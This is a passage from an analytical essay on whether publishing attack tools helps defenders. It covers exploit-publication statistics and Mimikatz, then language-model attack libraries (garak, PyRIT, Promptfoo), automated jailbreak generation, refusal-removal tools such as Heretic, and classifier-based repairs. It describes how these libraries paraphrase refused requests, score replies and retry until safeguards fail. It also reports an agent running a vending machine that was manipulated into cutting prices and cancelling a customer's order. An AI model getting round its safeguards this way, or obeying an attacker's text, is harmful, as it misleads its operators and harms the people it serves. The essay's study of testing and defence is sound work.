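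Investigators have other clues, such as an intruder's servers and choice of victims, so using a public tool hides only part of the evidence. Attackers can also blend in without one. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes groups that use only programs already on the victim's network and imitate its administrators. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that criminals often used in cracked copies, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. Better detection may have driven attackers away from it, as supporters of publication would expect. Attackers may also have moved to newer tools such as AdaptixC2.

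### Whether exploit code speeds up attacks

The Kenna studies are the largest attempt to measure what happens after someone publishes exploit code. Kenna Security examined almost 60,000 flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020. Exploit code was available for 6.5% of them, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (1.3 out of 6.5) and about 2.6% of the others (2.4 out of 93.5), nearly an eightfold difference. The first study in the series, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found a sevenfold difference.

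These numbers also limit how many attacks can be blamed on publication. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, so attackers often manage without it. Four-fifths of the flaws with public code had no recorded attacks. Publishing an exploit has also become less common. In *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*, the security company Tenable found public demonstration code for 2.6% of the flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2025, although the two companies may have searched different places.

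Among the flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations, as those without. Some flaws are so simple to exploit that attackers don't need code, which might have distorted the comparison. When the researchers repeated it using only flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the difference grew to nearly 30 times.

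The main difficulty is that people do not choose flaws at random when they write exploits. Researchers and criminals both want flaws in widely used software that can be exploited reliably, so attackers might have concentrated on the same flaws even if nobody had published anything. Some public exploits also copy attacks already under way, as Moore said of Metasploit's browser exploits, and in those cases the attacks led to the code.

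The Cyentia Institute followed the same flaws over time and found that recorded attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. This comparison controls for lasting differences between flaws, such as the popularity of the software, but not for other events in the same few days. Half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the flaw's publication, when attackers could also read the announcement and perhaps study the patch.

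Better detection does not seem to explain the jump in recorded attacks. Exploit code helps security companies write detection rules, so defenders might simply have been seeing more of the attacks already under way. Kenna Security checked whether many such attacks appeared as soon as a new rule started working, and found that less than 0.2% of all recorded activity fell on the first day of a rule's use. The rules also tended to arrive later when the exploit came out before the patch.

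The best-known result of the series is that attacks came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch than when the patch was first. The previous volume put the difference at 47 days, and the researchers explain that it grows with the length of the period they study. In that volume, attackers were ahead of defenders for 12 of 15 months when the code came first, compared with about nine months for exploited flaws in general.

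An unknown part of the 98-day figure may reflect slow vendors, because the researchers measured attacks from the date of the patch and flaws with early exploit code are likely to have later patches. Suppose criminals start attacking two identical flaws 60 days after the flaws become public. If one vendor releases a patch on the first day and the other takes 90 days, the attacks come 60 days after the first patch and 30 days before the second. The two measurements differ by 90 days, although the criminals behaved identically. Kenna's advice that researchers wait for the patch and then give customers additional time to install it still makes sense, since defenders lose little by the delay if early code brings them no measurable benefit.

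Recent figures from Google's Mandiant suggest that many attackers no longer wait for a patch or public code. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Exploits were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of intrusions. On average, attackers began exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before its patch. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security.

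Even with an average of minus seven days, many attacks may begin after the patch. The average would be the same if attackers began exploiting half of the flaws 30 days before a patch and the other half 16 days after it. Public code could still matter a great deal for the second half, and it could also help groups that arrive late to a flaw somebody else discovered. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the July 2025 patch, and three more did so after it. The flaw that Mandiant saw exploited in SAP's business software followed a similar course. Mandiant's figures do not show whether the later groups used published exploits, worked from the patches or obtained the method privately.

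The sample is also narrow. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers targeted attacks that the company investigated, so its clients are likely to face more determined intruders than an ordinary small business does. The figures are good evidence against the idea that skilled groups depend on public exploits, but not much use for judging the criminals who scan the whole internet for unpatched machines.

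None of this research shows what would have happened without publication. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar flaws or tools, some published and some withheld, where the choice to publish had nothing to do with how useful they were to attackers. Litvak can show that Lazarus used MemoryModule, but not whether the group would otherwise have written its own version in a week, bought one or given up. Kenna can show that attackers favour flaws with public code, but it can't tell how many attacks on those flaws happened because of the code. The benefits to defenders are just as uncertain, because nobody knows how many testers would have built or bought an equivalent tool.

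### The case of Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, warned Microsoft about a weakness in Windows before he published Mimikatz, and Microsoft eventually changed the product. He had found that Windows kept users' passwords in memory after they logged in. Windows encrypted the passwords but kept the key in memory too, so anyone who controlled the machine could recover them. Microsoft did not consider this a serious flaw because an attacker would need control of the machine first. Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011 to demonstrate the problem, and later published its source code.

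In its answer, Microsoft overlooked how intruders move through a network. An office computer may hold the password of an administrator who once logged in to repair it, and that password may also work on hundreds of other machines. An intruder who controlled one computer could use Mimikatz to extract such passwords and take over many others. Testers adopted it to show clients how far an intruder could get from a single infected laptop.

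Attackers adopted Mimikatz just as quickly. Fussell of IBM says it became a standard tool in state intrusions almost immediately. Within months, intruders had used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. They created false certificates, which somebody then used to spy on internet users in Iran. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, using code based on Mimikatz together with an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind the exploit three months earlier, but NotPetya could still reach patched machines by taking a password from an unpatched one and logging in. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military.

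In 2013, Microsoft released Windows 8.1, which by default no longer kept readable passwords in memory. A 2014 update let administrators stop older versions from storing them. In 2015, Microsoft added Credential Guard to business editions of Windows 10 to isolate login secrets from the rest of the system. It did not start turning Credential Guard on by default until 2022, and then only on business computers that met certain requirements.

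The case supports the claim that publicity forces repairs, since Microsoft dismissed a private report but later fixed the problem Delpy described. However, the first major change took more than two years, and older machines stayed exposed for much longer. It is also unclear why Microsoft acted. Testers' demonstrations may have persuaded the company, which is how supporters say publication works, or it may have responded to criminals and spies using Mimikatz against its customers, in which case the improvement depended on those customers being harmed. Both probably played a part, and nobody can say whether a public demonstration without a downloadable tool would have been enough.

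Delpy kept adding to Mimikatz, and it came to exploit several features of how Windows networks handle logins, so no single fix made it obsolete. Microsoft could not remove some of those features without breaking its customers' systems. Such a tool stays useful to attackers much longer than an exploit for one flaw.

### Who can put the tools to defensive use

Bejtlich made a broader objection in 2020 and 2021, arguing that offensive tools mainly benefit the "security one percent" while the harm falls on every organisation. By this he meant the few organisations with enough skilled staff to test themselves and act on the results. The imbalance arises because an attacker can use a new tool against any vulnerable machine on the internet, but each defender has to protect its own machines separately. He concluded that the tools were doing more harm than good.

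The available figures make his premise plausible. More than a third of the organisations in Gartner's 2018 survey had no cybersecurity staff, so they could hardly run exploits against themselves or write detection rules. The organisations in Kenna's data took weeks or months to fix flaws even though they used a specialised product for managing them, so other organisations are probably slower.

One reply is that small organisations benefit from other people's work. A bakery won't write its own YARA rules, but its antivirus software may contain one that Intezer or a competitor wrote after studying a public tool. The bakery can also hire a penetration tester for a few days. The large organisations in Bejtlich's one percent also include banks, hospitals and cloud companies that hold information about millions of people, so defending them protects more people than their share of organisations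 suggests.

The strongest reply is that a vendor can sometimes repair a product for everyone. When Microsoft changed the default in Windows 8.1, even customers who had never heard of Mimikatz were protected. But this depends on the vendor. Kenna Security found that organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. Repairs stayed ahead of attacks in all 24 months of the study for Google and Microsoft, but in only three months for the industrial supplier Siemens and the website software WordPress.

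Kenna credits Google's and Microsoft's results partly to frequent automatic updates, which do not require every customer to employ an expert. Bejtlich's objection is therefore weakest for software that updates itself, such as a web browser, where an exploit may lead to a repair on a billion computers within weeks. It is strongest for factory equipment, neglected websites and network settings that each owner has to correct. An exploit for an industrial controller may remain useful for years because the owner has to interrupt production to install a patch.

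Practitioners surveyed by the information-systems researcher Mario Silic agreed that dual-use security software could help attackers do harm and help others defend themselves. Their agreement does not settle Bejtlich's question of whether the harm is larger than the benefit.

### Published tools as training data

AI has added another possible harm from publication. The training data for language models can include attack tools and the articles that explain them. Fussell of IBM thinks this is why AI shortens the delay before inexperienced attackers can use a published technique.

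Capable AI models would weaken two common compromises in publishing security tools. Some researchers describe a technique publicly but keep the code private. This holds attackers back only while the code is hard to write, and a capable model makes writing it easier. Other researchers withdraw a tool when criminals start using it. Withdrawal was already unreliable because people keep copies, and deleting the original does not remove what a model has learned from it.

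Fussell expects more researchers to share their best work privately, and sees early signs of this in conference talks that leave out the code and in tools shared only with known testers. He thinks this would keep new techniques effective for longer and inform trusted defenders earlier. It would also make advanced work harder for newcomers to learn, and security companies that build detection rules from public research would need private sources. Bejtlich's one percent might then gain even more, since small organisations rarely belong to invitation-only groups.

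His argument is a forecast based on experience, without measurements. Mandiant's investigations can be used to check it only indirectly. Kutscher reports that malware had begun to query language models while running, but says that human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025. That assessment covers only one year in a fast-changing field, and it does not distinguish between what models learned from attack tools and what they learned from ordinary programming.

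The effect of any one publication would be particularly hard to isolate. A model trained on thousands of public exploits will probably learn little from another example of a familiar technique, but it might learn a lot from the first clear explanation of a new one. Defenders can also use models to analyze public code, as Hilt and Zahravi did when they searched GitHub for tools that criminals might adopt. If researchers moved their newest tools into private groups, such searches would no longer find them, and defenders outside those groups might first see a tool when an attacker used it against them.

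## What a library for attacking language models contains

A person can test a chatbot's safeguards by typing requests and reading the replies, but this is slow, and a language model may answer the same request differently the next time. Model-attack libraries automate this testing. Their makers compare them with older security tools to explain their design and to justify publishing them. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced *garak*, one of the main libraries, accept that its release might at first help malicious users. They still expect language models to become safer as people report the weaknesses they find, and point out that in computer security, published exploits led to research on defences. Whether that precedent fits depends partly on how similar the libraries are to the older tools.

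### One request's path through a library

Suppose a museum has instructed its chatbot to discuss only museum visits. A tester wants to find out whether visitors can get it to do other things, so he or she asks it for a pancake recipe. The request is harmless, but an attack library handles it the same way as a request for malicious code.

First, the library needs a connection to the chatbot. Garak calls this part a "generator", its term for anything that returns text when it receives text. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists more than 30 kinds of connection for that rival library, including one that operates a website through a browser. The Metasploit counterpart is the address of the machine to attack. A Metasploit exploit works only on machines that run the right software, often in the right version, but the tester could send the pancake request to any chatbot.

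The requests come from a store of tests. garak divides its store into probes, each of which tests for one kind of weakness, and a run can send thousands of requests. Some probes ask for malware. Others check for false statements or slurs, which can embarrass a business even if nobody is attacking it. Derczynski and colleagues liken adding a probe to adding an exploit to Metasploit, but Promptfoo's design is closer to Metasploit's. Its plugins supply the content of a request and its strategies supply ways of delivering it, much as a Metasploit user combines a payload with an exploit. One new strategy can therefore deliver every request in the store.

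If the chatbot refuses, the library can paraphrase the request or change its format. Metasploit similarly has encoders, which disguise a payload without changing what it does. Rewriting an ordinary sentence is less reliable because it may change the meaning. For example, a paraphrase of the pancake request could become a question about breakfast, which the chatbot might properly answer by saying when the museum café serves pancakes.

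A scorer then checks whether that reply breaks the museum's rule. The simplest scorers search for particular words. One that searched for "flour" would wrongly flag a refusal that mentioned flour and miss a recipe that used oats instead. garak also uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise one type of text, such as insults. A language model can also judge the replies. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes the requests, the target answers them and a third model grades the answers. A scorer is less necessary in Metasploit, because testers can easily tell when a payload has given them control of a machine.

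The library can use a failed attempt to write the next one. Promptfoo returns the earlier exchange to the model that writes its attacks, and repeats this until it finds a weakness or reaches a limit. garak's developers trained a small model for a similar purpose on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to misbehave, and they can retrain it on garak's successful attacks. By contrast, a Metasploit user whose exploit fails usually has to choose another one.

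At the end, the library writes a report. garak records every request, reply and score, logs the successful attacks separately and produces a summary. Promptfoo also reports how severe each weakness is and suggests steps for reducing the weakness. The tester might learn that the chatbot gave a pancake recipe in 3 of 50 attempts. A successful Metasploit user might instead get a command line on the museum's computer, which they could use to read its files.

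### Success as a judged probability

A result of 3 in 50 is uncertain in a way that a Metasploit break-in is not, because the chatbot varies its answers. Another 50 attempts might produce one recipe or six. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, gives this variability as a reason to test at scale. Repeated attempts also make at least one success more likely. If a request succeeds 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A report could correctly give either figure, but 64% is more relevant to the threat from a patient attacker.

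Scorer errors can distort the result even more. Suppose a library collects 1,000 replies, of which 10 break the rules. If the scorer catches all 10 but also flags 5% of the other 990, it will report about 60 successes, about five out of six of them false. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a review of Microsoft's library by the consultancy Rubinlake, Microsoft's documentation warns of false positives and advises users to review results before acting on them.

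Small samples can also make results unreliable. Derczynski and colleagues ran garak's attack-writing model through 20 conversations of five exchanges with each target, and found that 1.0% of GPT-3.5's replies and 2.9% of GPT-4's were toxic. The difference is about two replies in a hundred, too few to show that GPT-4 was worse. According to the software review site AppSec Santa, garak has since added confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could have shifted a success rate.

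Even a perfect scorer would need a rule that defines failure. The pancake recipe counts as a failure only because the museum wanted its chatbot to stick to museum visits, whereas a cookery site would want its chatbot to give the recipe. Derczynski and colleagues say that a model without a policy has no failure mode, and they reject using garak's results as a benchmark, or standard score for ranking models. Metasploit's users rarely face this problem, because almost any owner's rules would forbid a stranger from taking control of the computer.

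NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes the library as "nmap for LLMs". Nmap is a program that surveys a network by sending messages and analysing the responses, so the comparison makes garak sound less intrusive than it is. The network scanner SATAN could look for a flaw without exploiting it, which allowed its developers to publish the scanner and keep their break-in tools private. Jailbreak tests can't be separated from attacks in this way, because the surest way to find out whether a jailbreak works is to try it, and a successful test leaves the user with a working jailbreak.

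Testers can reduce the danger by using harmless stand-ins. One of garak's probes uses a harmless string of characters that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as malicious. But stand-ins may give misleading results. A chatbot that provides a pancake recipe might still refuse to write malware, because developers train models much harder to refuse dangerous requests.

### The main libraries in 2026

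Researchers shared benchmarks before they had general-purpose libraries. AdvBench, from 2023, gave them a common list of harmful instructions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how HarmBench extended this approach to automated attacks in 2024, with clearer scoring, while JailbreakBench emphasised runnable attacks and fixed test conditions. These projects made it easier to compare attacks and defences, but they were less useful to a company that wanted to examine its own product. A fixed list also goes out of date. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers learn to fix the problems on the list, so scores rise while the list becomes less like real use.

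garak is now a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, with outside contributors. NVIDIA's *garak* gives its aim as to "lift the LLM security poverty line", and the original paper says that security staff with no background in machine learning can use it to assess a model quickly. If they can, garak partly answers Bejtlich's complaint that attack tools mainly benefit a "security one percent".

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's products by attacking them before criminals do, built PyRIT and used it to replace some of its manual testing. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024 so that security professionals and engineers could look for risks in their own systems (Microsoft, 2024). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledges that more powerful tools, including PyRIT, can do more good or more damage. Microsoft has also built PyRIT into a commercial testing service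 (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft's *PyRIT*, which reached version 1.0 in July 2026, offers a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and components for custom tests. Microsoft invites people to join the project even if they are not experienced testers, but Rubinlake cautions that users still need security expertise to choose the goals, targets and scorers. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, goes beyond chatbots and tries PyRIT on threats to AI agents, such as tool misuse and the corruption of an agent's memory.

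Promptfoo began as a start-up in 2024. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they wanted to help developers test AI applications, then realised that adversarial tests delayed releases more than anything else. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and continue the open-source project. The project's GitHub page now describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, and anyone may still use and change the code under the project's licence.

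All three libraries therefore belong to companies that sell AI products or the chips that run them, whereas H. D. Moore developed Metasploit in his spare time while software vendors pressed his employer to fire him. A company that owns both a library and a model can fix the model before adding a new attack to the library. But it has less reason than an outsider to publish attacks that embarrass it, which weakens the claim that publishing attacks puts pressure on vendors. Promptfoo's founders have promised to keep supporting other companies' models, so one vendor's library can still expose weaknesses in another vendor's models.

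The libraries also contain techniques copied from one another. Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0 added techniques from garak, and a newer tool from the security company Dreadnode includes some of PyRIT's methods for rewriting requests. Withdrawing one library would leave much of its content available in the others.

### Tools that reduce the skill required

A published jailbreak may be hard to use because some researchers only describe theirs in a paper, and others release code that runs only in their own experiment. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry, a system that automatically converts such papers into working modules for a shared library. One language model turns the paper into a detailed plan, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan line by line and returns it for correction. The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions and compares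 its success rate with the published one.

Jailbreak Foundry reproduced 30 attacks in an average of 28.2 minutes each. Their average success rate was 0.26 percentage points above the published average, but results that were too high cancelled out results that were too low. Individual results differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 points, ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. On average, 82.5% of a module's code came from shared components, and the rest was specific to the attack.

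Eight of the 30 attacks had no official code, so the system worked from the text of the papers. This is direct evidence against the compromise of describing a technique but withholding the program. Fang and colleagues chose only papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, so vaguer papers might be harder to convert. But the system used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The models came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the models' safeguards evidently did not stop them from writing attacks on language models.

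Defenders benefit from the same speed. Fang and colleagues say that engineers can take weeks or months to add a new attack to a testing framework by hand, and in that time a developer may believe a model is safer than it is. Because all 30 attacks were in one format, Fang and colleagues could test 10 models with the same requests and the same judge. They have published their code.

Dreadnode's tool does not require users to program. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) complain that existing libraries require users to write code, adjust settings and interpret raw results. Their agent takes a goal in ordinary language, chooses suitable components, runs the test and writes the report. It can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms (ways of altering a request) and 130 scorers. Pairing 45 attacks with 450 transforms would give 20,250 combinations,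 too many for a person to learn to choose among.

In a case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, without any human-written code, and about 85% of its attempts succeeded. Dheekonda and colleagues say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. The case study is weak evidence of what a beginner could achieve, since Dreadnode's own specialists ran it and Llama Scout is only one model. But the agent clearly removes the need to write code, a barrier that the older libraries left in place. A hospital's computer technician could use it to test a new chatbot, and someone who cannot program could use it to look for jailbreaks. Both are closer to the Goldilocks zone, where publication adds the most capability, than an expert who could have written the test alone.

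### Jailbreak collections and safeguard-removal tools

A collection of ready-made jailbreaks consists of prompts that have worked before. It has no scorer and needs no connection to a model, so anyone can paste an entry into a chat window and read the reply. Libraries such as garak include such collections and also measure how often each entry works. Entries become less useful to both testers and attackers as developers train their models to resist them. A library that writes new requests can replace outdated entries, and its log of successes is in effect a new jailbreak collection for the model it tested. Publishing that log helps attackers far more than publishing only the success rates.

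The safeguard-removal tool Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann and other contributors, automatically searches for a version of an open-weight model that refuses as few requests as possible while otherwise behaving like the original. It measures the similarity with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two versions assign to each possible next piece of text and equals zero if they match exactly. The user does not have to understand the method or pay for expensive retraining.

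The Heretic website invites users to "take control" of AI and promises models that always follow their instructions. This argument appeals to the user's freedom and doesn't depend on any benefit to defenders. Many people don't need to run Heretic themselves, because modified models are already available online. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed.

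The research organisation FAR.AI publishes similar software for a defensive purpose. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) removes a model's safeguards to measure the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between the altered model and the original. Suppose a large model correctly answers 5% of the questions on a test of dangerous knowledge with its safeguards and 60% without them. Its gap is 55 percentage points. A small model might rise only from 5% to 15% because it contains little of that knowledge. Counting refusals would miss this difference, since both altered models might refuse nothing.

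Dombrowski and colleagues measured biochemical and cyber capabilities in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The gap widened as the models grew. The researchers hope that others will use the toolkit to evaluate open-weight models, and that the results will encourage work on tamper-resistant safeguards. They also say that bad actors can already remove current safeguards trivially, and if that is true, the toolkit added little to what attackers could already do.

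Encouraging better safeguards is a stronger reason to publish the measurements than to publish the removal software, because readers can learn that larger models have larger gaps without being able to alter a model. People designing tamper-resistant safeguards do need removal software to test them, but they are a small group of specialists, and FAR.AI could have given them vetted access. FAR.AI's best reason for open release is therefore that removal was already easy. This reason would not justify publishing a new method that defeated a safeguard the existing methods could not.

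### Which parts serve misuse

Some features of these libraries are useful almost only for testing. Confidence intervals help a developer tell whether a change made a model safer. Reports that group results by standard categories of weakness help a company show regulators or customers what it has checked, and Promptfoo's suggested remedies help it decide what to fix. A criminal who wants one working jailbreak has little use for any of these.

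The connection, the rewriting component and the retry loop are equally useful for attack and defence. The scorer also helps attackers, although it looks defensive, because the loop depends on it to recognise success. Without one, an attacker would have to read thousands of replies. If a developer published only the statistical and reporting features, users would have to supply their own attacks, and the organisations that most need help would be the least able to write them.

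Some of the tests in a library are more useful to criminals than others. A test for false historical claims is of little use to them. One garak probe checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. A developer can use the result to correct the model, but a criminal could publish malicious software under one of the invented names and wait for people to follow the model's advice.

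The libraries leave the question of permission to their users. Derczynski and colleagues say that people should use garak, like Metasploit, only with proper authorisation, but this is a request. Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains that the scanner runs on the user's machine and can attack anything the machine can reach. OpenAI's *Red teaming* sets stricter terms for the company's managed service, limiting customers to systems they own or have express permission to test. It directs people who want open-source software to Promptfoo. OpenAI therefore offers both a service with conditions on its use and a free tool that anyone can use to attack somebody else's chatbot.

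Promptfoo has one possible control that Metasploit lacked. Its attacks come from a cloud service, so the company could in principle notice abuse and cut off the user. A determined user could get around this by changing the open-source code to work with another model.

The provider of the target model can also intervene. Derczynski and colleagues could not get full results for a model from the AI company Cohere because its service rejected so many toxic requests. Thousands of adversarial requests from one account are easy to notice, although an attacker can spread them across many accounts. Nobody can monitor requests to an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately, but that attacker hardly needs a library, because using Heretic or an altered copy from Hugging Face is simpler. Model-attack libraries therefore help attackers most against hosted models, where the provider can see the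 requests and change the model.

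## Whether the flaws these libraries find get repaired

The defender-benefit argument assumes that defenders can repair the flaws an attack tool reveals. With ordinary software, the main problem is delay, because a patch often exists long before most organisations install it. The developer of a hosted language model can change it for every customer at once, but it is much harder to tell whether the change has worked.

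### Patching a program and repairing a model

Suppose a tester breaks into a server with Metasploit. The vendor's programmers find and rewrite the faulty code, the owner installs the patch, and the exploit fails when the tester runs it again. The patch might have missed a related flaw or broken something else, but the vendor knows which lines it changed and why the attack stopped working.

Developers can't repair a language model by rewriting a faulty line of code, because it learns to refuse from training examples and generalises from them imperfectly. If the museum's chatbot gives a visitor a pancake recipe, the museum can block that exact request, and the repeated test will fail as it did on the server. But a visitor who asks for crêpes may still get a recipe. Blocking every mention of flour would also stop the chatbot from telling visitors about the old flour mill.

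*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) measures both kinds of mistake. It starts from 400 cases, 50 from each of eight open-weight models, in which the model had given harmful help. Each case is accompanied by 19 generated variants of the harmful request, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 generated harmless requests that share its structure or alarming words. One score is the proportion of harmful requests that the repaired model refuses, and the other is the proportion of harmless ones that it still answers, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

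The researchers tried four repair methods, all of which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. Some repairs that blocked the harmful variants also made the model refuse harmless requests, even when its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed. A company that repeated the original jailbreak and then checked the MMLU score could easily mistake such a repair for a success.

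### What each party can do about a jailbreak

What happens after a test finds a jailbreak depends on who ran the test. A criminal will keep the jailbreak secret, so nobody repairs the flaw until the provider notices the abuse.

A business that builds on someone else's model can report the jailbreak to the developer, add its own filters, or limit what the model may do. Such limits are the nearest thing to a software patch, because they work even if the model is fooled. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The attacker, a model OpenAI had trained for the purpose, got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The system's minimum price was 50 cents, so that limit apparently held, but it was too low to be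 much use. A minimum based on each item's cost would have prevented the cheap sales. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and tests of new safeguards were still under way in July 2026.

This kind of limit doesn't help when the text itself is dangerous. If a chatbot can explain how to make a poison, the business has to rely on filters or on the model's developer.

A model's developer can respond to a flaw by retraining the model, adding classifiers or banning accounts. Retraining and new classifiers can protect every customer, whereas a ban stops one user without repairing the flaw. Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and later analysis of how people used the model.

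A person who runs an open-weight model privately may see nothing to repair. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) made versions of two open-weight models that rarely refused, as a step in training another model to find jailbreaks (*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*). Someone who has removed a model's safeguards on purpose will not install better ones, and the developer cannot change that copy.

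By contrast, a business that runs an open-weight model for its customers has good reason to repair the model and is free to alter it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a small add-on for this purpose. It reduced the success rate of three known kinds of jailbreak to 0% on the harmful requests in the test. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how well the add-on would hold up against a jailbreak designed with it in mind.

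### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published a series of repairs and measured their effectiveness and drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. A language model writes examples of each kind, and the researchers use them to train two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it, so the system can cut off a dangerous answer partway through.

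Over two months, 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak in the first prototype, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions on a subject. None of them found one, but the prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot.

A later version had much smaller drawbacks. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), says the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues add that it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, the subject the classifiers screened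 for.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded in this way. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the challenge's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A low success rate in automated tests evidently did not guarantee that the classifiers would withstand a week of determined human effort.

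The demonstration was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A criminal would have to find out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, although in normal service it could have investigated persistent users and updated them. The demonstration therefore tested how long one fixed version lasted, and provides little evidence of how fast the company can repair a flaw.

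Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then retested Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers and found two new kinds of attack that got past them. The attacks worked because one classifier checked only the request and the other only the reply, and each could look harmless by itself. The researchers replaced them with a classifier that checks the reply together with the request. This required more computation, so they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check uses signals from inside the guarded model, which take almost no extra computation because the model has already produced them.

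The researchers paid outside testers to attack each version and counted a flaw as high-risk if exploiting it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply checked together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
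| Cheaper check first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found three or four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts. They found one, and luck could explain part of the difference. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the last two versions, but the testers evidently missed some. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a less compute-intensive check first, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

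Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original work, but their own rebuild of the previous generation had a rate of only 0.073%. The improvement over that rebuild is modest, and the final version refused slightly more than the two before it. All of these rates are low, though, and they include requests that the system was right to refuse.

A partial repair can also make the remaining jailbreaks less useful. If an attacker has to disguise both the request and the reply, the model's task is harder and it may answer badly. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right when asked normally but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Someone following instructions for a dangerous chemical process would have trouble telling which steps were wrong. The researchers still worry that attackers could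 find other attacks that do less damage to the answers, because one of these two lowered the score less than the other.

### The repair of Claude Fable 5

The nearest equivalent to testing, patching and retesting a server came in June 2026. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then got past its cybersecurity safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The model returned on 1 July.

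Few software vendors could protect every customer so quickly. But the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how many. Anthropic deliberately blocks a margin of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It had made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it can narrow it later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) announced that an update had reduced how often the system switched to a less capable model after a biology question by about 85%.

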